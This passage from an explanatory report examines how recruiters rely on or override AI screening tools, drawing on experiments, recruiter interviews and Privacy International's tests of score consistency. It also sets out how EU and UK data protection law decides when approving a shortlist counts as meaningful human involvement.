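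| Accuracy of the tool | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better tool can make recruiters "fall asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool, which supports him. But they were not significantly quicker than recruiters with no tool, so the clearest finding is that the worse tool made people take longer. His other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more about an applicant, did not differ significantly.

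The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is weaker. When decisions were scored simply as right or wrong, the difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. On that measure, the group with the worse tool did better, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

Some retellings overstate his results. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In the study itself, recruiters with the 85% tool did slightly better than those without a tool, though not significantly.

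The table also shows that, in this task, recruiters with the 85% tool lost more by overriding good recommendations than they gained by correcting bad ones. They would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Instead, they departed from the tool's recommendation in about a quarter of cases and were right 74% of the time.

### Mistaken advice from software and from people

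Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, compared advice from software with advice from a person. They asked 694 French professionals who take part in recruitment to read an advert for a human resources manager and two CVs. One applicant matched the job exactly and the other was clearly less suitable. Some participants received no advice. The rest received a correct or incorrect recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or a fictional matching product called HR Predict.

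Without advice, 35.8% of participants ranked the weaker CV first. The share was 40% when the human expert wrongly recommended that CV and 55.4% when the software did. On a ten-point scale, participants without advice scored the better CV about half a point above the weaker one. Those who received wrong advice from the software scored the weaker CV higher. Correct advice from either source did not significantly change the gap.

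Yet participants said they trusted the human expert more, rating the expert's advice 0.44 points higher on a nine-point scale. The preference held even when both sources were wrong. A recruiter may sincerely say she is skeptical of the software's advice and still follow it.

The same researchers ran another experiment in which 746 professionals received advice from both sources. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, in *Comment l’intelligence artificielle transforme les pratiques de recrutement ?* (How artificial intelligence is changing recruitment practices), report these results:

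- Without advice, 65% of participants ranked the better CV first.
- When the software and the expert were both right, 80% did.
- When both were wrong, 48% did.
- When only the software was right, 60% did.
- When only the expert was right, 50% did.

When the advisers disagreed, the fall was statistically significant only if the software was wrong. Participants said they trusted the expert more, but the expert's correct advice did not cancel out the software's mistake. An employer therefore cannot assume that adding a second human opinion will cancel out the software's mistakes.

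Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2026), in *Un humain et une IA pour (mieux) présélectionner les candidats ?* (A human and an AI to preselect candidates better?), describe the same paradox in two experiments. Recruiters reported little trust in AI, but its advice still affected their decisions. The researchers are the same, so this is not an independent replication.

### Professionals who overrode the tool

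The largest of these experiments produced different results. The European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from human resources and half from banking. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*) first had 528 members of the public spend five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. The human resources professionals then chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of them, and earned money for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had got right. The bankers did a similar task with loans.

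Participants worked alone or with one of two tools. The "fair" tool based its predictions on age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" tool also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic tool might lead them to discriminate. Both tools showed how much each characteristic counted for or against an applicant.

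Participants with a tool mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when a tool's overall grade put one applicant two points ahead of the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following either tool's recommendations. Those with a tool earned no more than those without one.

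This weak influence still changed who benefited. Participants favoured women over men without a tool, showed no gender preference with the fair tool, and favoured men with the generic tool. The generic tool also made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the fair tool did not remove nationality bias. Participants' own preferences affected their choices as much with a tool as without one.

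The Commission has summarised the experiment in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one, and concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Both summaries are accurate, but someone who reads only the later one could wrongly conclude that the overseers did whatever the tool recommended.

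Gaudeul and colleagues describe what they saw as algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to a machine's advice even when the machine would do better. Other studies of recruiters had similar findings. *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm* (2020) reports that 135 recruitment professionals preferred advice from a human colleague in a series of hypothetical choices. In a 2026 study from the University of Münster, Charlotte Czernietzki and Johann Nils Foege found that recruiters were most positive about AI when it did standardised tasks and supported a human decision, and more critical of it for complex assessments. Perhaps the plainest example is Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters overrode a tool about 15% of the time after learning that it was almost never wrong.

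The same recruiter can show both automation bias, by accepting wrong recommendations, and aversion, by rejecting right ones. To correct a tool, she has to override it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 85 are right, and she overrides a quarter of them at random. She will reject about 21 right recommendations and correct about 4 wrong ones, so her accuracy will fall to around 68%. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did better than that with the tool that was 85% accurate, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes, but not enough to justify overriding it as often as they did.

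A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that recruiters are exercising good judgement, any more than a low one proves that they are rubber-stamping.

### Why people follow a wrong recommendation

**Saved effort.** Following a recommendation is quicker than checking it. Dell’Acqua models a recruiter who gains 1 from a correct decision and can either rely on the tool or pay a cost in effort, C, to find out the truth. Let P be the probability that the applicant is suitable, given the tool's output. The recruiter checks only if:

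C < P < 1 − C

If C is 0.2, the recruiter checks whenever P, the chance that the applicant is suitable, is between 0.2 and 0.8. She checks if the tool's output implies a 75% chance. When it implies an 85% chance, she accepts the recommendation without checking and is wrong 15% of the time. A more accurate tool produces more outputs near 0 or 1, so she checks fewer of them, and the final decisions can get worse.

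That last step depends on the model's assumption that checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption for simplicity and expects the basic tension to remain without it. But his recruiters were right only 72% of the time without a tool, so accepting the recommendation of a tool that is right 85% of the time may be sensible as well as easy. The model fits best where a recruiter can easily discover something decisive that the tool has missed, for example by phoning a former employer.

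Whether accepting a wrong recommendation counts as automation bias depends on what else the person knew. The first French experiment comes close to a clear case, because participants who received the wrong advice could also read the better CV. But Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux hesitate to call the result automation bias. More than a third of the participants without advice also chose the weaker CV, and those with advice may have assumed that the software had picked up a cue they had missed. That assumption is reasonable if the tool is good, but recruiters often can't tell whether it is.

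**Anchoring** is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to the first figure they see, even when they know it is unreliable. A recruiter who sees a fit score of 58 before opening a CV might raise it to 65, when she would have given the applicant 80 without seeing the score. Unlike saved effort, anchoring can affect someone who reads every line. It probably contributes to the results above, but none of these experiments isolates it. To do so, researchers would need to compare people who see the recommendation first with people who record their own judgement before seeing it.

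Recruiters can learn when to distrust a tool only if they find out when it was wrong. In the training rounds of Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who rejected a suitable applicant saw a message that the person should have been interviewed. He reports that recruiters with the 75% tool learned to work with it and improved. Employers can't give their recruiters this feedback, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. In interviews after Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, participants complained that without feedback they could not judge the tool's performance or their own.

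Algorithm aversion may depend on feedback too. Dell'Acqua cites Dietvorst and colleagues, who found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Recruiters see a tool's mistakes mainly on the shortlist, so they might become too suspicious of the shortlist and remain too trusting of the rejections. None of these experiments tested this.

### How far the results apply to recruiters at work

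In all four experiments with professionals, a tool's recommendations affected their choices, but none of these experiments shows them following a tool as closely as the public did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Severe bias towards white applicants in well-paid jobs moved the public's choices by 41 percentage points, while the software's wrong advice in the first French experiment moved professionals' choices by about 20 points. Professional skill may explain some of the gap, but so may differences in the applications. People can use a recommendation to choose among four equally good applicants without passing over a better one, but a visibly better CV gives them a reason to disagree.

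Applicants are often nearly tied, particularly when they have used the same AI tools to write similar documents. The results from members of the public may therefore be a fair guide to borderline cases but a poor one when an applicant stands out.

Experience doesn't have a consistent effect. In exploratory analyses, Wilson and colleagues found that hiring experience made no difference to how people responded to the tool. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that recruiters with more expertise, measured by years of experience and number of applications screened, were more likely to follow wrong advice from the software. Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters were more willing to depart from the tool. With the 75% tool, they gained about three percentage points in accuracy over colleagues without a tool, while less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing. With the near-perfect tool,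 experienced recruiters gained 11 points and less experienced recruiters gained 17. Independence becomes a disadvantage as the tool improves, so an employer has to know how good its tool is before it can say which kind of recruiter it wants.

The participants also had little at stake. Wilson and colleagues paid everyone the same fee whatever they chose. Dell'Acqua and the Joint Research Centre paid small rewards for good choices, and no applicant's job depended on the outcome. Recruiters at work may be more careful because a real person will get the job, though a hiring manager who wants a shortlist quickly may make them less careful. They might also have to defend an override to a colleague, which nobody in these experiments had to do.

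The tools also differed from commercial products. Wilson and colleagues used simple recommendations and say that researchers should also test tools that give scores. Each of their participants saw only one set of applicants at each level of bias. A recruiter who works through hundreds of shortlists has more chances to notice that nearly all the applicants on them are white, if she thinks to look.

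The experiments probably make correction look easier than it is at work, because every participant could see the applicants the tool had not recommended and could choose one with a click. A recruiter who receives 60 green-marked applications out of 1,000 has to look for the other 940.

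## What do recruiters do with the tool's output at work?

In the experiments, researchers chose the task, the applicants and what appeared on the screen. At work, recruiters have their own vacancies, managers and deadlines, and they choose how much of a tool's output to read. There is less evidence about what they do with it, and much of that evidence comes from their own accounts.

### What recruiters claim and what they describe

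Surati and colleagues interviewed their 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. They found 19 of them by searching LinkedIn for employers with active job adverts and messaging 560 people, 41 of whom expressed interest. One more was a professional acquaintance, and two came through referrals. Participants had to have used generative AI in hiring, either in their current job or in one they had left within the past eight months, so the study can't show how common such use is.

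In interviews of about an hour, the researchers asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, to help them remember accurately, and worded some questions so that admitting to AI use would feel normal. But they did not watch anyone work, and three participants withheld details because of company policy. Participants may also have wanted to appear careful. The same problem affects the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on over 30 employers that talked to the regulator voluntarily. If recruiters exaggerate how careful they are, their admissions of carelessness are more believable than their claims to be in control.

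Most participants said they alone made the decisions. One called herself "the deciding factor". The recruitment director whose team uses Gemini to draft rubrics said the team didn't use AI for any real hiring decisions.

Some of their descriptions don't fit these claims. One recruiter's office uses an internal AI tool for the first screening. She compared it to a filter that stops her wasting time, and said she doesn't necessarily have to double-check the people it filters out, because she trusts it. The recruiter whose agent approves about 15% of candidates said she could move those candidates to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control, because she was the responsible one and the bot would only do what she told it.

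That is a version of the "I set the criteria" defence, which fails if the agent misapplies her instructions. Interviews with the people the agent approves may reveal its mistakes to her, but the people the filter removes never get an interview. Trusting the filter is therefore more worrying, even though "almost blindly" sounds worse.

These two may not be typical. Surati and colleagues listed the AI features of the commercial products that came up in the interviews, and noted that participants had not explicitly mentioned using several of those features, including AI-led screening and candidate filtering. The woman who called herself the deciding factor said she didn't trust AI at all for screening, so her claim may be accurate for that stage.

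### How far down the list recruiters read

Computer records don't depend on recruiters' own accounts of what they do. At Jobindex, a Danish job portal, software offers recruiters a list of 100 recommended people before they search the CV database themselves. Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters did not look at this list in 21,695 of 58,765 jobs (37%). The recruiters chose when to use it, often based on how difficult the job seemed.

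Viewing a candidate here means only seeing a short summary in the search results. Recruiters could contact people without opening their CVs, and probably often did, since they opened a median of 16 CVs per job but contacted a median of 21 people.

Jobindex told its recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people per job and to spend less time on each job in busy periods. It had also set the recommended list at 100 candidates because earlier records showed that recruiters viewed about that many. So how far recruiters read down the list depends partly on their employer's instructions. Kaya works for Jobindex, which gave him access to the data.

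Employers that screen actual applicants may have far more to read. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed four million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. The average post attracted 2,404 applications. The software did not recommend about 42% of applicants, which left roughly 1,400 per post. Reading those applications at three minutes each would take 70 hours, so an employer would probably need a second filter.

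Bommasani and colleagues believe that employers are very likely to reject anyone the software does not recommend, but they acknowledge that they don't know how hiring managers used the recommendations. They also cite earlier research on smaller numbers of applications, in which applicants ranked in the bottom half still reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. Recruiters evidently look beyond the top of the list when its length is manageable. None of these records shows how often a recruiter with 1,000 applications looks through the applicants the software did not recommend.

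### Influence before anyone applies

Surati and colleagues argue that AI influences hiring well before anyone approves a shortlist. They call generative AI an "invisible architect" because recruiters use it to write the job requirements, interview questions and scoring rubrics used later to judge applicants. Recruiters also use it to summarise what applicants say. A recruiter can then make every choice herself but still rely on criteria written by AI and information it selected.

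One recruitment director said his software finds patterns in his team's conversations with people and produces an ideal profile. That profile is the basis for a job description and then an interview plan, so a mistaken preference in it can affect every later stage.

The director who used Gemini gave an example of how this goes wrong. His team scored applicants with an AI-generated rubric that nobody had reviewed. When the interviewers reached item seven, they realised they had not asked about it and wondered whether they should have. The director said the item should never have been there. According to Surati and colleagues, the mistake led to inappropriate rankings, even though people had done the interviewing and scoring.

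Summaries can have a similar effect. One recruiter passes AI summaries of his interviews to the hiring manager. The transcripts are available, but he said people very rarely read them. If a summary leaves out an applicant's best answer, the manager has no reason to look for it.

Surati and colleagues sometimes overstate their argument. One participant said the interview software made no decisions and only produced transcripts, but also used it to find everything an applicant had said about pay. Surati and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, though finding passages on a topic is closer to searching than to judging.

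The interviews also include no comparison with criteria written by people. A manager who reuses last year's job advert may never have thought about its requirements either. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would have to draft criteria for the same job with and without it and see whether different applicants got through. Still, the interviews weaken the "I set the criteria" defence, because a recruiter who barely edits a chatbot's draft has approved the criteria but hasn't set them.

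### Pressure to use AI

Recruiters did not always choose to use these tools. One said her company was asking them to. Another said that using AI to be more productive would be a corporate goal for the following year, and that her manager had told everyone on her team to look for ways to use it more. Participants also saw colleagues finish work faster with AI and feared falling behind.

Some employers believe they have no choice but to use AI. A recruitment director predicted that companies that didn't use it would die. A chief executive thought avoiding it would make her company less competitive, but when a colleague insisted that the team needed a company ChatGPT account, she wondered whether it really did.

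Pressure to adopt a tool can lead to pressure to agree with it. A recruiter whose objectives include using more AI may hesitate to report that she spends half the morning correcting it.

Participants disagreed about the benefits. One said AI saved 60% of the working day, while another had seen no large increase in the number of people recruiters placed in jobs. Both could be right, because several recruiters said they now spend time investigating whether applicants and their experience are real, and this could use up the hours they save on notes and emails.

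### Skills lost and gained

Deskilling means losing an ability because a machine now does the work. Surati and colleagues found the clearest signs of it among junior recruiters. One recruiter with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she feared being unable to do her job without it. When the interviewer asked what she should not use AI for, she couldn't think of anything.

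Another recruiter has a chatbot write screening questions about technologies she doesn't understand. She said that she was "just reading from a prompter" and that proper training would teach her much more. If she can't tell a good answer from a bad one, she has little basis for disagreeing with a screening tool's score.

The same recruiter also learns from AI. She asks it to explain technical job descriptions in ordinary language. This helps her talk to applicants, who may hang up if she mispronounces the name of a technology. Another participant had ChatGPT write Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and can now do a lookup herself. A third expected newcomers to take fewer notes than his generation but to have a set of new skills.

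These findings rest on what people said about themselves in a single interview. Nobody tested their skills before and after they started using AI. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for the juniors, since some may never have had the skills. That could be harder to fix than lost skills, because an experienced recruiter who is out of practice still knows what a careful reading of a CV involves.

### Gut feeling and culture fit

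Recruiters used to hope for CVs that closely matched the job description, but several participants now treat a close match as a warning sign because they suspect the applicant had a chatbot rewrite the CV. One recruiter becomes suspicious when she sees words in bold. If the employer also uses CV-matching software, the wording that raises an applicant's score may make the recruiter doubt them.

Recruiters who no longer trust documents turn to other evidence. Participants talked about "gut instinct", "vibe checks" and culture fit, meaning how well someone would suit the team. Some also thought AI could not take over this part of the job. One said the software lacked her knowledge of a team's "microculture".

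Surati and colleagues warn that this may increase bias, since previous research has linked judgements of culture fit to unintentional discrimination. One participant agreed that her own bias was part of all her hiring and had mixed feelings about it. But recruiters relied on culture fit long before ChatGPT, and the researchers have no earlier interviews that could show an increase.

Other participants thought AI made them fairer. The director who used Gemini hoped it would help him get past his recruiters' biases and find people they had not considered. The chief executive described an applicant she had not wanted to hire because someone on the team already knew her. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well on take-home assessments and got the job.

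In that case the tool's output corrected a person's judgment, the reverse of what human oversight is supposed to achieve. The executive concluded that ChatGPT was not biased, but the story shows only that its recommendation did not reflect her particular objection. She also had separate evidence from the assessments that the recommendation was sound.

### Identical CVs, different scores

The information the software shows recruiters also affects what they can notice. In January and February 2026, Privacy International, a British campaign group, tested the free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It published the results in *Humanless Resources?* that July.

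Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how the group used its own old job descriptions to create ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members acted as applicants, one for each role, and each submitted the same CV to all ten adverts for their role. They then repeated this with a CV that ChatGPT had written from their list of previous jobs and the full text of the advert. They also did video interviews with Talenteria, giving the same scripted answers each time.

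The table gives some of the results.

| What the applicants submitted repeatedly | Platform | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal officer's own CV | Talenteria | 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10 |
| Technologist's own CV | Talenteria | 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10 |
| Technologist's ChatGPT CV | Talenteria | 4.4 and 4.57 out of 10 |
| Technologist's ChatGPT CV | Manatal | 55% and 78% |
| Legal officer's interview answers | Talenteria | 4.9 and 6.0 out of 10 |

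Some results were steadier. Manatal gave the technologist's own CV 28% in eight out of ten cases. The interview results are less clear than those for the CVs, because the software asked different follow-up questions and sometimes repeated a question or failed to ask the next one.

The inconsistency matters most near a cut-off. Privacy International set Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6, and the legal officer's CV scored both above and below that. The software also did not apply the rule reliably. Every technologist application scored below 6, but it rejected only two. Both had scored 2.83, but it did not reject others with the same score. It left three legal officer applications unsorted, including one with a score of 7.

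Both platforms scored the ChatGPT CVs higher than the ones the staff had written, although the ChatGPT versions omitted the names of employers and universities. The technologist's ChatGPT CV still contained a placeholder for the degree, but its lowest score on Talenteria was more than a point above the highest score for the technologist's own version.

Privacy International describes this as apparent "AI favouritism", but suggests that keyword matching may explain it. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because ChatGPT was given the advert and used its language, while the staff wrote minimal CVs. A third CV, carefully tailored to the advert by a person, would have shown whether the software favoured AI writing or just familiar phrases. With only two applicants, the tests also can't show how often this happens. But either explanation would put a well-qualified applicant who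 describes her work in her own words at a disadvantage.

Manatal did not reply to Privacy International. Talenteria (2026) replied that the tests used a free trial with older models. It said it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to GPT-5 models and replaced broad default criteria, such as "skills", with specific requirements from the job description. It denied deliberately favouring AI-written CVs but acknowledged that a heavily tailored CV may score higher because it contains more matching terms. These changes may have improved the scores, but Talenteria published no new test results.

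Talenteria also pointed out that qualified people may judge the same CV differently. The objection is fair because Privacy International did not ask several recruiters to score the CVs, so it did not show that the software was less consistent than recruiters are. Privacy International replied that people can at least explain their reasons.

### What a recruiter could check

Both platforms gave a short written assessment with their scores. In one example, Talenteria's software gave the legal officer 7 out of 10 and listed less than three years of relevant experience, below the seven years needed for a higher score. A recruiter could check the experience figure against the CV and question whether the job required seven years. But she could not find out why the score was 7 rather than 5 or 8, because neither platform explained how it calculated scores from CVs.

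Changing the criteria didn't make the calculation any clearer. When Privacy International added proficiency in a United Nations language to the requirements on Manatal, a legal officer's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. The score may have risen because the CV was written in English, which was one of the languages, but the recruiter would have had to guess that.

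A tool's explanation can reveal its mistake, but a recruiter might never read it. Privacy International set a question about programming languages on Talenteria, with Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer. The applicant named three of the five, plus others including Rust and SQL, and received one star out of four and "No match". The software's explanation was that Java and C# were missing and that the answer included languages not on the list. A technical recruiter who read this could see that the applicant might well be suitable. But the feature exists to disqualify people immediately, so the recruiter might have no reason to open the file. Talenteria says such questions are for strict requirements, such as a licence or the right to work. Privacy International says the set-up page did not mention this.

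Recruiters don't ordinarily see this inconsistency in scoring, because each applicant normally applies once and gets one score. A recruiter who sees 6.9 beside one name and 5.8 beside another will naturally think the first applicant is better, though Talenteria's scores for a single CV differed by more than 1.1 points.

During the tests, recruiters could move an applicant to another folder but could not change the score. They could therefore override the result, but a colleague who later found a low-scoring applicant among those accepted might assume somebody had made a mistake. Talenteria says recruiters can now replace the match score with their own. Privacy International welcomed the change but noted that the software's score still comes first, so recruiters would already have seen it when they chose theirs.

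## When does approving a shortlist count as a human decision in data protection law?

Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives a rejected applicant more rights if the rejection was what lawyers call a solely automated decision, meaning that no person had a meaningful part in it. She can then ask for an explanation, give her side and have a person review her application. An employer who says that a recruiter decides every case is therefore also claiming, perhaps without realising it, that these rights don't apply.

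### What European law expects of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

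In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an employer cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve" as a token gesture. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Authority and competence roughly correspond to the causal power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer.

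Courts and regulators have since looked at what reviewers did in practice. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic, and it treated deactivations as solely automated decisions. It also applied Article 22 to profiles that Ola kept of its drivers, including a fraud probability score. An employer in a similar dispute would need evidence of what its recruiter did with the applicant's file.

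National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports a more recent fine against an online platform that deactivated accounts when its system detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Nobody had assessed the cases, so employers can learn little from the fine about how much review is enough. The company can still appeal. The article itself describes routine approval of a system's recommendation as unlikely to be sufficient, and lists rejecting a job application among the decisions that Article 22 may cover.

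The closest case to recruitment comes from Spain, where the data protection authority, the AEPD, sent a warning in September 2026 to a company that planned to use an AI tool to score and rank CVs. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*, the company had called it a support tool and said a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD replied that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion. Europa Press' *La AEPD avisa que el uso de la IA en el análisis* (The AEPD warns that the use of AI in analysing CVs) adds that, in the regulator's view, whether Article 22 applies depends on how the tool actually works and how much people intervene.

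The AEPD did not find that anyone had broken the law, because the company had not started using the tool and a warning of this kind is preventive. But it did not accept the description "support tool" as an answer.

### When the score itself is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a different question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* explains that a consumer had failed to get credit because of his SCHUFA score. He asked the agency to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase his data. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

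The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On Law360's reading, the involvement of people at the bank made no difference because they nearly always followed the score.

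The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The same gap can arise in recruitment when an employer sees an applicant's score but only the vendor knows how it was calculated.

The judgment is about credit, so applying it to job applicants is an argument by analogy, but the analogy has support. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Bird & Bird lawyers Nils Lölfing and Ruth Boardman read the ruling as covering preparatory steps in general. Hamburg's data protection commissioner responded to the judgment by giving AI that pre-sorts job applications as an example of what it could affect. He added that the person who makes the final decision needs expertise and enough time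 to question the machine's first decision.

The recruiter with 1,000 applicants rejected all 940 who scored below the cut-off, a stronger pattern than "almost all cases". She read the other 60 applications and invited 12 people to interview, so a high score alone was not enough to get an interview. On the SCHUFA reasoning, the tool probably decided the 940 rejections, while the recruiter may well have decided the other 48.

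"Draws strongly" is harder to apply when the recruiter reads every application. Suppose she reads all 1,000 and agrees with the tool in 95% of cases. That rate would be the same whether she copied its scores or formed her own view and agreed because the tool is good. Whether she drew strongly on the scores depends on whether she would have decided differently if the same applicant had come with a different score, and an employer's ordinary records don't show that. The court did not have to deal with this problem, because nobody suggested that the bank had independently assessed each borrower and happened to agree with SCHUFA.

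SCHUFA also differs from a typical vendor because it produces scores on its own account and supplies them to lenders, while a vendor often handles applicants' data on an employer's instructions. In that case the employer is the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use the data, and so has the duties under Article 22. The ICO says in *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, a draft written before the UK changed its law, that one provider can be a controller for some of its work and only a processor, acting on instructions, for the rest. Extending the SCHUFA ruling to recruitment would therefore not necessarily make the vendor responsible, but it would mean that an employer could not escape Article 22 just by putting a person between the score and the rejection email.

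### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes Case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that enabled him to understand and challenge the decision.

The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the judgment, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen. It can't refuse just because its algorithm is a trade secret. According to Mondaq, it must give the disputed material to the authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

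Handing over a formula would not be enough either, because few people could follow it. The court suggested that it might help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the simple scoring tool described earlier, such an explanation is easy to write. Under the second set of weights, Applicant A had 40 for experience and missed the cut-off of 75. With 64 she would have passed:

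(0.3 × 90) + (0.5 × 64) + (0.2 × 80) = 75

If the employer tells her this, she can check whether 40 was a fair mark for her experience or whether the software missed one of her jobs. An honest explanation would be much harder to write for a language model that gave her 63% and might give her 71% tomorrow.

This right to an explanation applies only if the decision was solely automated. An employer who believes that a recruiter decided will not explain the tool's logic. Without that explanation, the applicant has little chance of showing that the recruiter merely followed the tool. She can still ask for a copy of her personal data. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making, points out that profiling can create new personal information about someone. The copy should therefore normally include her score, but it may not reveal whether anyone opened her CV.

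### What changed in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. UK courts do not have to follow CJEU judgments made after the end of 2020, including SCHUFA, though they may take them into account.

Under the old article, solely automated decisions with significant effects were unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied. The new articles allow an organisation to make them on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it provides certain safeguards. An employer can now rely on its "legitimate interests" after weighing them against the applicant's. The ICO's *Introduction* to *Recruitment rewired* describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. A company that uses one tool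 to reject applicants in both Dublin and Manchester may need an exception for the Dublin applicants but not for the Manchester ones.

The stricter approach still applies to special category data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religious belief or trade union membership. An employer that bases a solely automated decision even partly on such data needs the applicant's explicit consent or has to meet another narrow condition. CVs often contain this information, such as a gap for cancer treatment, a post at a church or two years as a union representative. If the software reads the whole CV, the employer may struggle to show that none of this affected the score.

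The new Article 22A also puts the test of human involvement into the legislation itself. A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of its new guidance, a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
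- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

The reviewer should carry out this review for every decision about an applicant. Spot checks are not enough, because the applicants nobody checks have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, so an employer who looks at the file only after sending a rejection hasn't made a human decision. The ICO wants employers to record what the reviewer did.

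These criteria require more than the authority and competence in the European guidelines, particularly on training. A recruiter who can overturn any score but does not know what the tool measures would not meet them. But they set no minimum time per application and no required number of overrides. In one ICO example, an HR manager issues a warning for lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. The ICO treats her decision as human. Clocking-in times are easy to check and understand, unlike a score for "resourcefulness".

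### What the regulator found

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired* on 31 March 2026 but gathered the evidence before the new articles took effect. It focused on matters that are much the same under both versions of the law, including the test of human involvement.

ICO staff contacted 37 employers, meeting 16 by video and corresponding with the other 21. Some employers demonstrated their tools or supplied risk assessments and privacy notices. Most of the employers thought they were unlikely to be making solely automated decisions. The ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were, though these are not necessarily the same 16 it met. It wrote to them with recommendations, which they all agreed to act on.

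The regulator found likely solely automated decisions at 43% of the employers it contacted, but this is not an estimate for employers in general. The regulator had picked them from web searches and case studies on vendors' websites, then read their privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily in what was neither an audit nor an investigation, and they chose what to show. Careful employers also have more reason to take part than careless ones. The figure could therefore be too high for employers as a whole and too low for heavy users of screening tools.

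Employers and the ICO disagreed mostly about low-scoring applicants. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select people for the next stage by hand, which the employers regarded as human involvement. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring applicants.

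In one case study, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager can see every score and every applicant's answers, and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she starts with the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, and that they are solely automated decisions.

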